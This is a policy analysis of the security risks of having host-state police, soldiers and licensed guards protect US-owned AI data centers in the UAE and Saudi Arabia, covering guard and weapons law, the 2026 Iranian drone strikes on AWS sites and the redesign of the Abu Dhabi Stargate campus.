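# Security Risks of Relying on Host-State Forces to Guard Foreign-Owned AI Compute

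## Foreign-owned AI compute and the people who guard it

An AI data center is one or more buildings that hold the specialized chips companies use to train artificial intelligence models and run them for users. This capacity is usually called "compute", a term that *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) uses to cover the chips, data centers and infrastructure that AI systems need. US companies now build a good deal of it abroad, where electricity, permits and capital are sometimes easier to get. The host country's government writes the laws that apply to these sites and commands the local police and army. Under local law, the people allowed to carry weapons at a site are often host-state forces, meaning the police, soldiers, national guard or other armed public servants of the host country.

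The force best able to repel an attacker answers to a government whose interests may differ from the owner's. "Owner" here means the foreign company that owns the computing equipment or the models on it, and "operator" means the company that runs the site, which may be a different firm. Researchers have written a fair amount about the security of overseas AI sites but very little about host-state guards at them, so part of the evidence has to come from mines, airports, military bases and chip factories.

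### What is inside the building

Chips are the largest single expense in an AI data center. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts them at $20 billion to $24 billion for each gigawatt of capacity, nearly half the combined cost of the data center and its power supply. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), standalone Nvidia processors such as the H100 are portable enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal.

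The servers also hold model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Even a site used only for inference, which means answering users' questions, needs a copy of the weights. Microsoft's planned UAE data centers are for inference, so they carry this risk too.

Customer data is the third asset, and some of it may belong to the host country. M42, an Emirati healthcare company, had collected about 700,000 DNA samples for a government-sponsored genome project when the CSIS group visited, and Emirati law generally requires health data to stay in the country. A host government can therefore have its own interest in what happens on the servers.

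Network equipment connects all this to the outside world, and power and cooling equipment keeps it running. Brookings points out that an attacker who disables cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Much of the power and cooling equipment is usually outdoors, in yards and on roofs, so a guard with no access to the server rooms may still be able to stop the site from working.

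Security planners have long experience with valuable goods in foreign countries, but mostly with physical goods such as oil and gold. A stolen gold bar is visibly missing, and the police may recover it or an insurer may pay for it. Model weights can be copied while the original stays in place and keeps working, so the owner may never learn of the theft. Even if the owner does, recovery is hardly possible, because the return of one copy doesn't show that no others exist.

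The loss can also reach beyond the company. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a rival state with stolen weights could wipe out what might be years of technological advantage. How much the thief gains depends on how quickly competitors would have caught up anyway. The same agenda warns that because many of a model's safeguards reside in the weights, a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but this is less reassuring than it would be for a physical asset because copying leaves little trace.

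### From the fence to the server room

Data center companies layer their physical protection so that an intruder has to defeat several barriers, each of which takes time. The outer perimeter consists of the fence, gates and grounds. The inner perimeter surrounds the rooms that hold servers, network equipment and security controls.

According to *Perimeter Layer* by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, the company staffs the gates at the outermost layer with security officers, and supervisors watch both the officers and visitors by camera. Anyone who wants to enter must apply with a business reason, which an access manager reviews. AWS's *Data Center Controls* describes permissions that cover only named layers and expire after a set time. Authorized staff escort visitors. Server-room doors require more than one proof of identity to enter and a badge to leave. If someone forces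 a door, the alarm goes to the company's own security operations centers, which work around the clock and may be in another country.

This design limits the trust placed in the guards. They stand at the perimeter, while others monitor them and decide whom they let through.

Google protects its data centers in a similar way. *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* (Wong, 2020), an employee's account of a tour, describes six layers of security, including a tubular doorway that reads a badge, scans the visitor's eyes and admits one person at a time. The loading dock is physically isolated from the rest of the building, and a guard must be present whenever a shipment arrives or leaves. Ordinary guard duty there puts a person next to the hardware, which matters when the guard does not work for the company.

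The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out much stricter requirements, for sites that could plausibly withstand the most capable state attackers. It borrows heavily from US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The innermost zone must have unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, with interlocking double doors at every entrance. Two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and everybody else needs a continuous escort. The draft sets alarm response times of five minutes where sensitive material lies in the open and fifteen where it is locked in approved containers.

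Those last two requirements conflict at an overseas site. Five minutes is too short for a patrol to drive in from town, so the responders have to be stationed at or near the fence. But if they are host-state police, they count as outsiders under the escort rule, even in an emergency. The owner then has to choose between delaying their response and opening the most sensitive rooms to armed people it has not vetted.

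### Who hires, admits and instructs the guards

Who guards foreign-owned AI compute depends on who owns the building, the chips and the models. Public documents seldom describe guard contracts at particular sites, so the division of duties below is partly an inference from how operators say they generally work.

A US company that runs its own site has the most control. AWS operates data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and Iranian strikes damaged three of them in March 2026. Under its published practice, AWS appoints the people at the gate, keeps the list of who may enter, and gives the guards their orders. But its control is limited. Foreigners cannot own land in some parts of the Gulf, and *Tips for US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (2025), by the law firm Covington, reports that most data center projects there rest on long-term rights to use land that someone else owns. Police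 or soldiers posted outside the fence take orders from their own commanders, even when those orders conflict with the company's post instructions.

A US company may instead be a tenant in a building that a local firm owns. At the time of the CSIS visit, G42, the UAE's leading AI company, and its data center subsidiary Khazna were building three sites for Microsoft, two of 30 megawatts and one of 100. The 100-megawatt site has room for about 50,000 to 60,000 H100-class chips. Microsoft says its $15.2 billion investment in the UAE includes more than $5.5 billion in capital spending on the continuing expansion of its AI and cloud infrastructure there.

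In this kind of building, the landlord would normally hire the gate guards and control the grounds, the loading dock and perhaps the power yard. The tenant decides who passes through its own inner doors. SecurityWeek reported that Google, which places some servers in other companies' data centers, adds identity checks there that it controls independently of the landlord. Those checks can keep a landlord's guard out of the server room, but they give the tenant no authority over the guard, who takes instructions from the landlord and may never have seen the tenant's rules.

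The CSIS authors toured one such building, a 21-megawatt site that G42 and Khazna built for Microsoft. The controls looked to them like normal US commercial practice, although they could not fully verify what G42 told them. (The UAE government paid some delegates' travel costs but had no say in the text.) They were more concerned that commercial controls might not be enough, since these were designed to stop privacy breaches and cybercrime rather than a determined attack by a state. That concern applies equally to sites in the United States.

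The foreign company has least control where a local company owns both the site and the US-made chips in it. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, comes close to this pattern. Gizmodo's *Fleeing Data Center Backlash at Home, American AI Startup Sets Up Shop* lists AWS, xAI, Microsoft and the startup Together AI among its partners, though their terms may differ. A foreign developer that runs its model on a local company's machines is a customer, and the local company hires and directs the guards and decides who enters. The developer can rely only on its contract, any technical protection it can put around the weights, and any conditions that US export rules attach to the chips. Where the state also controls the local company, it may make little practical difference whether the guards work for the company or the police.

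### How much compute this concerns

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, made the broadest attempt so far to survey who runs data centers outside the United States. They searched public sources for 193 countries through the third quarter of 2024 and found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion.

US companies operate 48 percent of that total by investment value, or roughly $170 billion, but only 18 percent of the projects by number. American operators evidently run the big sites. Among projects with reported AI uses their share is higher:

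| Operator | All projects, by number | All projects, by value | AI projects, by number | AI projects, by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Host-country companies | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The main weakness of the data is the bottom row, the projects without a known operator. Leaving them out raises the US share of value to about 75 percent. Richardson and colleagues call their result an initial estimate, and it predates the large Gulf deals of 2025. The 48 percent figure is also of limited use for questions about guards. It counts a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it, so it combines US firms that control access to their own sites with US firms that rent space in sites someone else controls.

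They were interested in legal authority, which two states can claim over the same data center, one because it is on its territory and the other because one of its companies runs it. They note that actual control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. The host has almost all the enforcement power at the site. For example, the US government can give orders to an American operator's managers in Abu Dhabi but not to the police outside the building.

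### Stargate UAE

The best-known case is a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi, unveiled on 15 May 2025 with the presidents of the UAE and the United States attending. The campus would cover 10 square miles (26 square kilometers), have a capacity of 5 gigawatts, and be the largest outside the United States. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centers. The two governments reserved the computing capacity for large US cloud companies and other approved providers. Egan writes that the wider agreement included plans to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

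A week later six companies announced the first large tenant, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. According to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), on Mohamed bin Zayed's website, G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and Cisco provides networking and network security. The Japanese investor SoftBank is the sixth partner. The companies expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The project was the first in OpenAI's program to build AI infrastructure with foreign governments, and the UAE agreed in return to invest in Stargate sites in the United States.

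Stargate UAE therefore resembles the tenant arrangement, with American operators inside a complex that G42, an Emirati company, builds. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). An operator with a complaint about the guards might find that its landlord and the state's security leadership are the same person. None of the launch announcements identifies the force that will protect the site or the owner of the chips.

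### What an owner has to fear from its protectors

At a data center, espionage means secretly obtaining information such as model weights, customer data or the layout of the defenses. Coercion means using control over the site or its staff to extract a concession, without taking ownership. Seizure means taking physical control of the site or its equipment against the owner's will, whether or not legal title changes hands.

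Espionage requires much more access than coercion. A spy has to reach the inner perimeter or recruit someone who works there. A commander at the gate can apply pressure by delaying the technicians' shift change or turning back a fuel truck, and can call it a security check.

A host government usually has good reason to protect the site well. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China to obtain American chips, and a scandal over stolen weights would badly damage its ambition to become a world center for AI. But Emirati officials also told the CSIS group that they meant to keep broad economic relations with Beijing, and one government strategist privately described a complete break as "anathema". Brookings argues more generally that even close allies have their own legal and intelligence systems, and that a host state could use its control over expensive, immovable infrastructure during a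 diplomatic dispute. A company that doubts the loyalty of a police force or an army can't dismiss it as it could a guard contractor, and it can't easily move the building.

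## Who may lawfully carry arms at the site

A company that wants guards it can dismiss has to hire them privately, which both the UAE and Saudi Arabia allow. But the UAE's published rules leave almost no way for a private guard to carry a gun, and public descriptions of Saudi guard law don't mention firearms. An owner in either country should plan on unarmed private guards and armed state forces, unless the interior ministry has agreed in writing to something else.

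### Private guards in the UAE

The United Arab Emirates' main statute is *Federal Law No. (37) of 2006 Concerning Private Security Companies*. Under Article 3, a guard company needs security approval from the police or the Ministry of Interior before it can get a license. Under Article 5, the interior minister may cancel that approval or suspend the company at any time if the company no longer meets the conditions, goes beyond its tasks or gave inaccurate information. The authorities must also approve each guard before the company appoints them (Article 11) and may inspect the company's records at any time (Article 19). Anyone who provides guards without approval faces a fine of at least 500,000 dirhams (about $136,000).

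Article 12 limits guard companies to preventive protection and keeps them out of law enforcement. A private guard can control a gate, watch cameras and hold a suspected thief, but the police handle criminal investigations.

Much of the practical detail is in the interior minister's 2008 regulations, which appear in the UAE Ministry of Justice's *قوانين جزائية خاصة* (2025), an Arabic collection of special criminal laws. Security guards must be employed through a security company, except at family homes, and UAE nationals must own at least 51 percent of that company. A US operator therefore can't put guards on its own payroll. AWS says it appoints the officers at its gates, and in the UAE it presumably does so through a licensed local firm.

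The regulations define guards broadly to include anyone, in uniform or plain clothes, whose job is to control access to a protected building, watch over property or information, or respond to security alarms. An owner that wants its own employees to control the server-room doors should find out whether they need guard licenses. The rule probably can't be enforced in practice against staff in another country who approve access requests.

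License requirements also depend on the type of site. A general guard license covers places such as industrial areas and commercial premises, while "vital facilities" have a separate license class. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (48) Of 2019* (2019) sets the fee for a company license of this class at 20,000 dirhams (about $5,400), so private firms can evidently work at such sites. But a guard must work as a general guard in the UAE for a year before applying for the specialized license. If the authorities classify an AI campus as a vital facility, the owner can't bring in experienced guards from another country and post them there immediately.

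A company also needs permission in each emirate where it works. Dubai has its own regulator, which licenses guards, camera operators and alarm technicians and inspects security equipment, according to the Security Institute's *Security Industry Regulatory Agency*. Fines under Dubai's law reach 500,000 dirhams and can double for a repeat offense within a year, according to Gulf News' *Mohammad Bin Rashid partially amends law regulating security industry*. An owner with sites in both Abu Dhabi and Dubai should expect to deal with two sets of officials.

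### Whether those guards may carry guns

Article 16 of Law 37 appears to let a private guard company's employees carry weapons if the security bodies and competent authorities approve and both the company and the employee hold licenses. Anyone who violates the article faces imprisonment and a fine of at least one million dirhams (about $272,000).

The regulations are much stricter. Article 105 forbids a guard on duty to carry a firearm, any part of one, or any other weapon that can fire a projectile. Guards may carry batons up to 60 centimeters long and restraints such as handcuffs, provided the company issues them and the authorities approve. The regulations define "armed guarding" as the presence of a police guard. For example, the authorities can require a cash van's private crew to take along an armed police officer in certain cases, such as after a specific threat, and the company pays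 a set fee for the officer.

Officials intended this division when they wrote the rules. Colonel Ahmed al Hantoubi, head of the ministry's private security section, said in The National's *Security guards to be allowed canes* that there were no new plans to arm guards because crime levels did not require it. The security manager of one large guard company agreed, saying that his guards slept eight to a room and might use weapons for revenge.

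The cautious reading is that private guards may not carry guns until the ministry replaces the regulations or grants an express exception. The version of the regulations in the UAE Ministry of Justice collection of October 2025 still bans firearms. There is a legal argument that a 2017 decree-law overrides the ban, because it amended Article 16 nine years after the regulations came out, and a newer statute normally prevails over an older regulation. But Article 16 leaves the types of weapon, and the conditions for using them, to the regulations.

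A second statute adds further obstacles. The United Arab Emirates' *Federal Decree Law No. 17* (2019) governs weapons generally, and three of its articles bear on guards:

- Article 17 restricts licenses to possess or carry weapons to UAE nationals.
- Article 19 exempts people whose job or position requires a weapon from licensing requirements, under rules in the implementing regulation.
- Article 24 prohibits carrying weapons in vital facilities, even with a license, but exempts employees who receive weapons to perform their duties.

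The UAE government's public safety page, updated in November 2025, gives a stricter account. It mentions the restriction to citizens and the ban in vital facilities but omits the exemption for employees on duty. The exemption does exist, and the law firm Galadari reads it the same way in *The UAE Federal Decree-Law No. 17 of 2019*. Its examples of vital facilities are ports, oil fields, banks and financial facilities. The list doesn't include data centers, but it isn't exhaustive.

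On a generous reading, Article 19 might cover a foreign guard whose post requires a gun, but no owner should rely on that without a written ruling. Article 24 only removes the ban on carrying a weapon at a particular kind of site. The guard still needs lawful authority to have the weapon, which for a private guard is governed by Article 16 and the 2008 regulations.

The licensing authority can refuse an application without giving reasons and must coordinate with the State Security Service. Even a license would give the owner little assurance, because the minister can withdraw it early whenever security requires it. The holder must then place the weapons at the authority's disposal. The weapons law also applies in free zones, where companies often set up to benefit from separate business rules.

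The statute also authorizes the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun, to write its implementing regulation. This gives the person who controls Stargate UAE's landlord authority over the detailed rules on who may carry a weapon there.

The October 2025 collection lists no amendments to the weapons law. Lawyers still need to check for later changes and for any unpublished permission the Ministry of Interior has given a particular company.

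### Private guards in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia also permits private guards, but they must be Saudi citizens and their companies must be wholly Saudi-owned, according to Saudipedia's *Law of Private Security Services* (2025), an entry in a Saudi online encyclopedia. The citizenship rule covers every employee of a guard company, according to a Public Prosecution statement in Ajel News' *All employees of security service firms must be Saudis* (2022). A US security contractor could therefore own up to 49 percent of a UAE guard company but no part of a Saudi one.

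Saudi rules may be more flexible than the UAE's about who employs the guards. The Saudi Ministry of Human Resources and Social Development's *Ministerial Resolution* (2022) sets working conditions for guard companies and for organizations that must have civilian guards and employ them directly. This suggests that some sites can employ their own guards, which the UAE forbids. A foreign owner that did so would control training and discipline more directly, but the guards would still have to be Saudi.

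Sources differ on which version of the Saudi private security law is current. SAMA's *Law of Private Security Services* (2007), a page in the Saudi central bank's rulebook, lists the law as Royal Decree M/24, with regulations from the following year, and marks it as in force. Saudipedia dates the original law to 2005 but reports that a new one followed in 2022. Saudipedia also gives two different maximum fines, 50,000 and 500,000 riyals (about $13,000 and $133,000). The lower figure matches the prosecutors' 2022 statement, and the higher one may come from the later reform. An owner's lawyers should get the current Arabic text from the official gazette before they draft a guard contract.

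None of these accounts settles whether a private guard may carry a gun. Saudipedia describes the guards as civilians whose employer must supply the "necessary tools" specified in the regulations. Those could be just radios and handcuffs, or they could include weapons. The owner should ask the Ministry of Interior and assume that private guards will be unarmed until it answers.

At petroleum, industrial and service facilities, the High Commission for Industrial Security, founded in 1977, also regulates security, safety and fire protection. It licenses guard companies to work at industrial and oil sites and inspects their performance. It also reviews security projects and evacuation plans and runs drills with other agencies.

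Saudipedia's *High Commission for Industrial Security* (2025) lists thirteen sectors under the commission's supervision, including electricity, water, petroleum and research laboratories, but not data centers. A power plant built to serve a data center might still come under the commission as an electricity facility, in which case the site could have different regulators for its generators and its server halls. The interior minister chairs the commission's board, and its members include the heads of general intelligence and state security. An owner who submits its security plans for review gives them to an agency these officials help direct, so whether the commission covers any part of the site deserves an early inquiry.

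### The UAE National Guard

The UAE weapons law exempts the armed forces, police and security forces from licensing, so any of them can carry arms at a data center without a permit. One of them, the National Guard, specializes in protecting infrastructure. Until 2023 it was called the Critical Infrastructure and Coastal Protection Authority. Binnie (2023), in *IDEX 2023*, noticed the new name on two patrol vessels at an Abu Dhabi arms fair. The authority had its headquarters at a military base in Abu Dhabi and combined a coastguard with a land force that protected the emirate's energy infrastructure.

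*Protection agency to unveil contracts*, an older article in The National, describes the Critical National Infrastructure Authority, which then oversaw 26 strategic assets in Abu Dhabi, including power stations, water plants, and oil and gas facilities. The agency had spent several billion dirhams on surveillance systems, fences, patrol boats and specialist weapons training. One of its colonels said it was waiting for orders from "higher authorities" to take over facilities in the other emirates.

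Neither account mentions data centers, and there appears to be no public record of the National Guard protecting one. It might guard the Abu Dhabi campus or only the power plants, or the local police might handle all of the security. An owner needs to ask which force is responsible for each part of the site. The colonel's remark suggests that any National Guard role would come from a government order, which the owner may have little chance to negotiate.

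### The four options compared

Besides host-state forces and the two kinds of private guard, an owner might hope for soldiers from its own country. The table compares these four options. Much of it is based on general practice, because neither government has published guarding terms for AI data centers.

| Option | Who approves | Who pays | Who commands | Who may use force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
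| Host-state forces | The host government | Depends on the agreement; the state may charge the owner | Police or military officers | The force, with firearms and whatever police or military powers local law gives it |
| Armed licensed guards | The interior ministry or police; in the UAE, after coordination with state security | The owner, through the guard company | The guard company, following the owner's post instructions | Firearms barred under the UAE's published regulations; unconfirmed in Saudi Arabia |
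| Unarmed guards with police response | The police or interior ministry for the guards; police commanders for the response | The owner for the guards; usually the state for an ordinary emergency response | The guard company until the police arrive, then the police | Guards within narrow limits; police with firearms |
| Foreign troops by treaty | Both governments | Whichever government the treaty names | Officers of the sending country | The troops, within limits set by the treaty |

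Unarmed guards with police response fit the published UAE rules best, and probably the Saudi rules too. But the wait for police could easily exceed the response times in the draft SL5 standard. The owner could ask for a permanent police post just outside the fence, which would shorten the response without routinely placing armed officers inside. This arrangement also needs a clear handover rule, because the police commander takes over from the private guard at the gate on arrival.

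Cost is unlikely to decide the matter. The fee table in the UAE Cabinet resolution lists a "security escort" at 2,000 dirhams a day per guard. The table doesn't define the service, but this may be the fee for a police guard. At that rate, ten guards every day would cost 7.3 million dirhams a year, or about $2 million, which is a tiny fraction of the price of the chips.

If armed private guards were available, the owner could choose the company, write its instructions and replace it for poor work, and the site would still have an immediate armed response. But a UAE license would probably have to name an Emirati guard, the employer would be majority Emirati-owned, and the minister could withdraw the license, so the guard's loyalties might not differ much from a police officer's.

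A company can't arrange foreign troops by itself. Its home government would have to agree to station soldiers at a commercial building, and the host would have to accept foreign soldiers authorized to use force on its territory. The UAE weapons law's exemptions for foreigners were made for other purposes. Guards accompanying visiting delegations can bring in weapons, on condition of reciprocity, and foreign diplomats can get weapons licenses. A permanent military guard at a data center would need its own agreement between the two governments, covering among other things who could prosecute a soldier who shot someone.

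### How much independence private guards provide

Hiring private guards gives the owner more control over everyday security. The contract can specify where guards stand and which doors they may open, and the owner can insist on replacing anyone who breaks the rules. A corrupt guard who has no gun or police powers is also less able to force a way into the server rooms.

The state nevertheless learns a great deal about these guards. Under the 2008 UAE regulations, a guard company must report each new contract within seven days and the location of each newly posted guard within 24 hours. It must also file a report every Sunday. From these reports the authorities can work out how many guards a data center has and who they are, and an official could use the names to recruit an informant there.

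Training and experience requirements strengthen the guards' connection to the state. The institutes that train guards must belong, directly or indirectly, to the Ministry of Interior or the police, unless the minister grants an exception. A security manager needs 15 years of experience in policing, security or the armed forces, or 10 with a university degree. Many managers are therefore likely to be former officers. The manager who worried about armed guards was a retired brigadier general, and he told The National that he had a good relationship with the police. That relationship is useful in an emergency, but it could make him reluctant to turn away a former colleague who arrives without the owner's permission.

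The regulations also make it harder for a guard to refuse an official. A guard who disobeys the licensing authority's monitoring staff can be fined 500 dirhams, and a security manager who ignores the authority can be fined 5,000. Obstructing the authority's work can bring the heavier penalties of Law 37, including imprisonment. These rules concern the supervision of guard companies and don't give every police officer a right to enter a server room. But a guard on a basic wage of perhaps 2,000 dirhams a month, the legal minimum for a foreigner, may not want to argue about the limits of an official's authority.

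The government's strongest leverage is over the guard company's license, which the minister can suspend without acting against the data center or its owner. A company that loses its license must end all its contracts within two months. Because the owner may not hire guards directly, the site could then depend on state forces until another company took over. The UAE had 404 licensed guard companies when the ministry announced the regulations, so replacements should exist. An owner can shorten the gap by keeping a second company under contract whose guards are already approved and know the site. That would help if the first company lost its license for its own failings, but much less if the government wanted the site to go without private guards, since the same ministry licenses every company.

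## What state protection offers and where it stops

The UAE's published rules leave private guards unarmed, so the owner of a data center there has little choice about who provides armed security. But even owners who could choose have good reasons to want state forces.

Police officers can arrest a suspect, search a car outside the fence and, where local law allows, shoot. The state's intelligence services may warn them of an attack while the attackers are still planning it. If ten officers at the gate are too few, their commander can call for hundreds more and then for the army. Only a government can close the roads around a site, ban flights over it or defend it against missiles. An armed group that attacks a police post must also expect the state to hunt it for years, which a guard company cannot do.

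State protection also spares the owner from running an armed force in a foreign country. A company with its own armed guards has to store weapons, train the guards to use them lawfully and answer for anyone they shoot. When police guard the site, most of that burden falls on the government. The owner may also have a legal claim if the protection is poor. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) explains that investment treaties typically promise "full protection and security", which obliges the host to take due care to protect foreign investments from harm. The promise helps only an owner whose home country has such a treaty with the host, and national security exceptions may weaken it in wartime.

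Most of these advantages come from the state's wider resources rather than from the individual guard. The state can share intelligence warnings, close roads and provide air defense without sending police into the building, and a patrol outside the fence can call reinforcements as well as one inside. A police post just outside the fence therefore gives the owner much of the benefit.

### The 2026 strikes

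On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf countries that host American forces. On 1 March Shahed 136 attack drones hit two AWS data centers in the UAE, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Another drone struck near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. (Hickey and colleagues date the strikes to 2 March.) The Uptime Institute, a data center research body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

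The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and the water used to put out the fires caused more damage. Outlook Business' *AWS UAE Data Center Hit Amid Iran-Israel War, Regional Services Disrupted* (2026) reports that emergency crews cut all power to one of the UAE sites because of the fire. That was probably the right decision, but it also meant that host-state officials took control of a foreign company's site in an emergency.

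AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, which have separate buildings and power supplies so that one accident can't stop them all. The March strikes took two of the three UAE zones offline, and people across the Gulf lost access to banking, payment and food delivery services. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and the whole region went offline.

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) then claimed another strike on Amazon's Bahrain data center on 21 July. In *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, Goldman (2026) describes it as a missile attack and reports that satellite images show extensive damage. He counts at least five data centers in the region that Iran and the United States have attacked, including one in Iran.

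On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere. AWS was still repairing the other two UAE zones and expected to give news of restored service "in the coming months". For Bahrain it promised only a further update in early 2027.

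The threat remains. TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran had a list of American economic targets in the region to attack if the conflict resumed, and specifically mentioned AI data centers.

All the reported strikes came from the air, so the war severely tested the Gulf states' air defenses but not the guards at the gates, who might have handled a burglar or a gunman well.

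### How much the air defenses stopped

The UAE's air defenses performed well by the government's count. According to running totals published on 10 March by Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, the UAE had intercepted 1,385 of the 1,475 drones it detected, or 94 percent, while the other 90 fell inside the country. It had destroyed 241 of 262 ballistic missiles, another 19 had fallen into the sea, and only two had struck UAE territory. By 6 April the UAE had engaged 519 ballistic missiles, 26 cruise missiles and 2,210 drones, according to Aletihad's *UAE air defences successfully intercept 12 ballistic missiles, 2 cruise missiles* (2026). Bahrain does not appear to have published a comparable count.

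A 94 percent interception rate still leaves a data center in danger, because a single drone can do lasting damage. If each drone independently has a 6 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 12 drones at one building has a 52 percent chance of landing at least one (1 − 0.94¹² ≈ 0.52). With 20 drones, the chance rises to 71 percent. These estimates are rough. Interceptors posted at the site could lower these odds, but the interception rate can also be much worse on a given day. On 10 March, the defenses stopped 26 of 35 drones, or 74 percent.

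Iran appears to have targeted the data centers in the first days of the war. Al Jundi's *Ministry of Defence* reported in an early tally, from about 2 March, that 44 drones had landed in the UAE. So few drones would be unlikely to hit two AWS buildings by chance. Iranian state television also said the IRGC had attacked the sites deliberately.

Deterrence did not work against Iran either. A strong host state can deter criminals and militias, but the UAE and Bahrain became targets partly because they host American bases. An owner who relies on a state's protection is also exposed to attacks by that state's enemies. American ownership added to the danger. The IRGC published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir.

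An owner is also unlikely to recover such losses from the host. A treaty duty of due care does not guarantee protection, so a government that intercepted 94 percent of the drones could reasonably argue that it had met the duty. Insurance is not an easy substitute. Goldman reports that premiums for data centers are rising steeply and that some insurers are refusing certain risks.

### The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

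The war has changed plans for the 5-gigawatt campus that includes Stargate UAE. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening the project, with a map supposedly showing its location. Two people familiar with the matter later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran has attacked.

In September The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that the UAE was quietly revising the plan, based on six people familiar with the matter. Instead of a single campus, the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Construction of the first gigawatt would continue at the original site with some added protection against air attack. The changes under consideration include:

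- drone and missile interceptors, along with electronic jamming equipment
- blast-resistant concrete and some underground construction
- extra backup power and cooling
- sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as data the military uses.

Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan. G42 said work was progressing as planned and the project's details were under continuous review. OpenAI also reported good progress. A few days later, however, MSN's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease, so its commitment as the first tenant is less certain than the 2025 announcements suggested.

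Emirati officials have reportedly concluded that the campus needs a different layout, stronger buildings and its own air defenses, none of which gate guards can provide. This is a reasonable response to what happened in March. Dispersal limits how much one strike can destroy, and backup cooling helps a site survive a hit on its power yard.

The redesign would also make guarding harder in some ways. Each of the ten sites would need its own gate, response force and vetted guards, and the sites may fall under several emirates' police forces. More fiber-optic cable would run between buildings, outside any fence. An underground hall has fewer entrances for an intruder to try, but whoever controls those entrances can also shut the owner out more easily. Because the state would almost certainly operate the interceptors, the owner would depend even more on the host's armed forces.

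### Matching protectors to threats

The table shows which protector suits each threat. Except for the entries on air attacks, it is based on the general powers and limits of police and soldiers, because there is no public record of how state guards have performed at AI sites.

| Threat | Main protector | What host-state guards add | Where they fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | The owner's locks, alarms and private guards | Arrest and armed backup | May arrive after the intruder has reached the servers |
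| Armed group | State forces | Firepower, reinforcements and early warning | A gunfight may wreck the equipment they are defending |
| Drone | Police for a small drone flown from nearby; air defenses for a military one | A search for the pilot, a cordon and help after a hit | Rifles are a poor last defense against a long-range attack drone |
| Missile | State air defenses, perhaps with allied help | Evacuation and rescue | Cannot intercept it |
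| Insider | The owner's access rules, escorts and monitoring | Background checks, investigation and arrest | Unlikely to notice a technician copying model weights; may be the insider |
| The host itself | The owner's home government, contracts and technical limits on access | None | Take orders from the government that poses the threat |

Only a state can reliably defend against a large armed group, a military drone or a missile. These are now serious threats in the Gulf, so owners should know which air defense unit covers a site and who can order it to fire before building there.

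A state guard is much less useful against an insider. A police officer who stands at the same door every day learns the shift patterns, the staff's faces and where the cameras are, so the posting itself gives the officer insider access. Police background checks can help screen technicians, but an officer has no reason to report a technician who is secretly working for the host's intelligence service.

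State guards do not protect a site from the host state itself. Hickey and colleagues list several things a host might do in a conflict besides failing to protect a site, including taking it over for emergency use and restricting the company's access. The host would enforce such orders with the same guards the owner relies on to keep everyone else out.

### Whether soldiers make the site a lawful target

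An owner might also worry that armed protection would turn a civilian building into a military one. Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker may aim only at military objectives, and every other object is civilian. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets two conditions for an object to be a military objective, and both must hold at the time of the attack:

- By its nature, location, purpose or use, the object makes an effective contribution to military action.
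- Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage.

Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol, but the same definition binds them as customary law.

Whether a data center is a lawful target depends mainly on its present or future use. Just Security gives the example of a site that processes military intelligence or runs military AI, which would clearly contribute to military action. The company's military contracts aren't enough to make a building a target, because that particular building has to serve the military. If there is doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the building as civilian.

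Iran justified the July strike on Bahrain partly by describing Amazon, in a Telegram post, as a cloud provider for US military intelligence. Amazon does share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud program with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but that doesn't show what its Bahrain sites were used for. US rules generally require cloud contractors to keep government data in the United States or on American bases unless an official authorizes otherwise. In March, The Intercept (2026) found it unclear whether the AWS sites had any military use.

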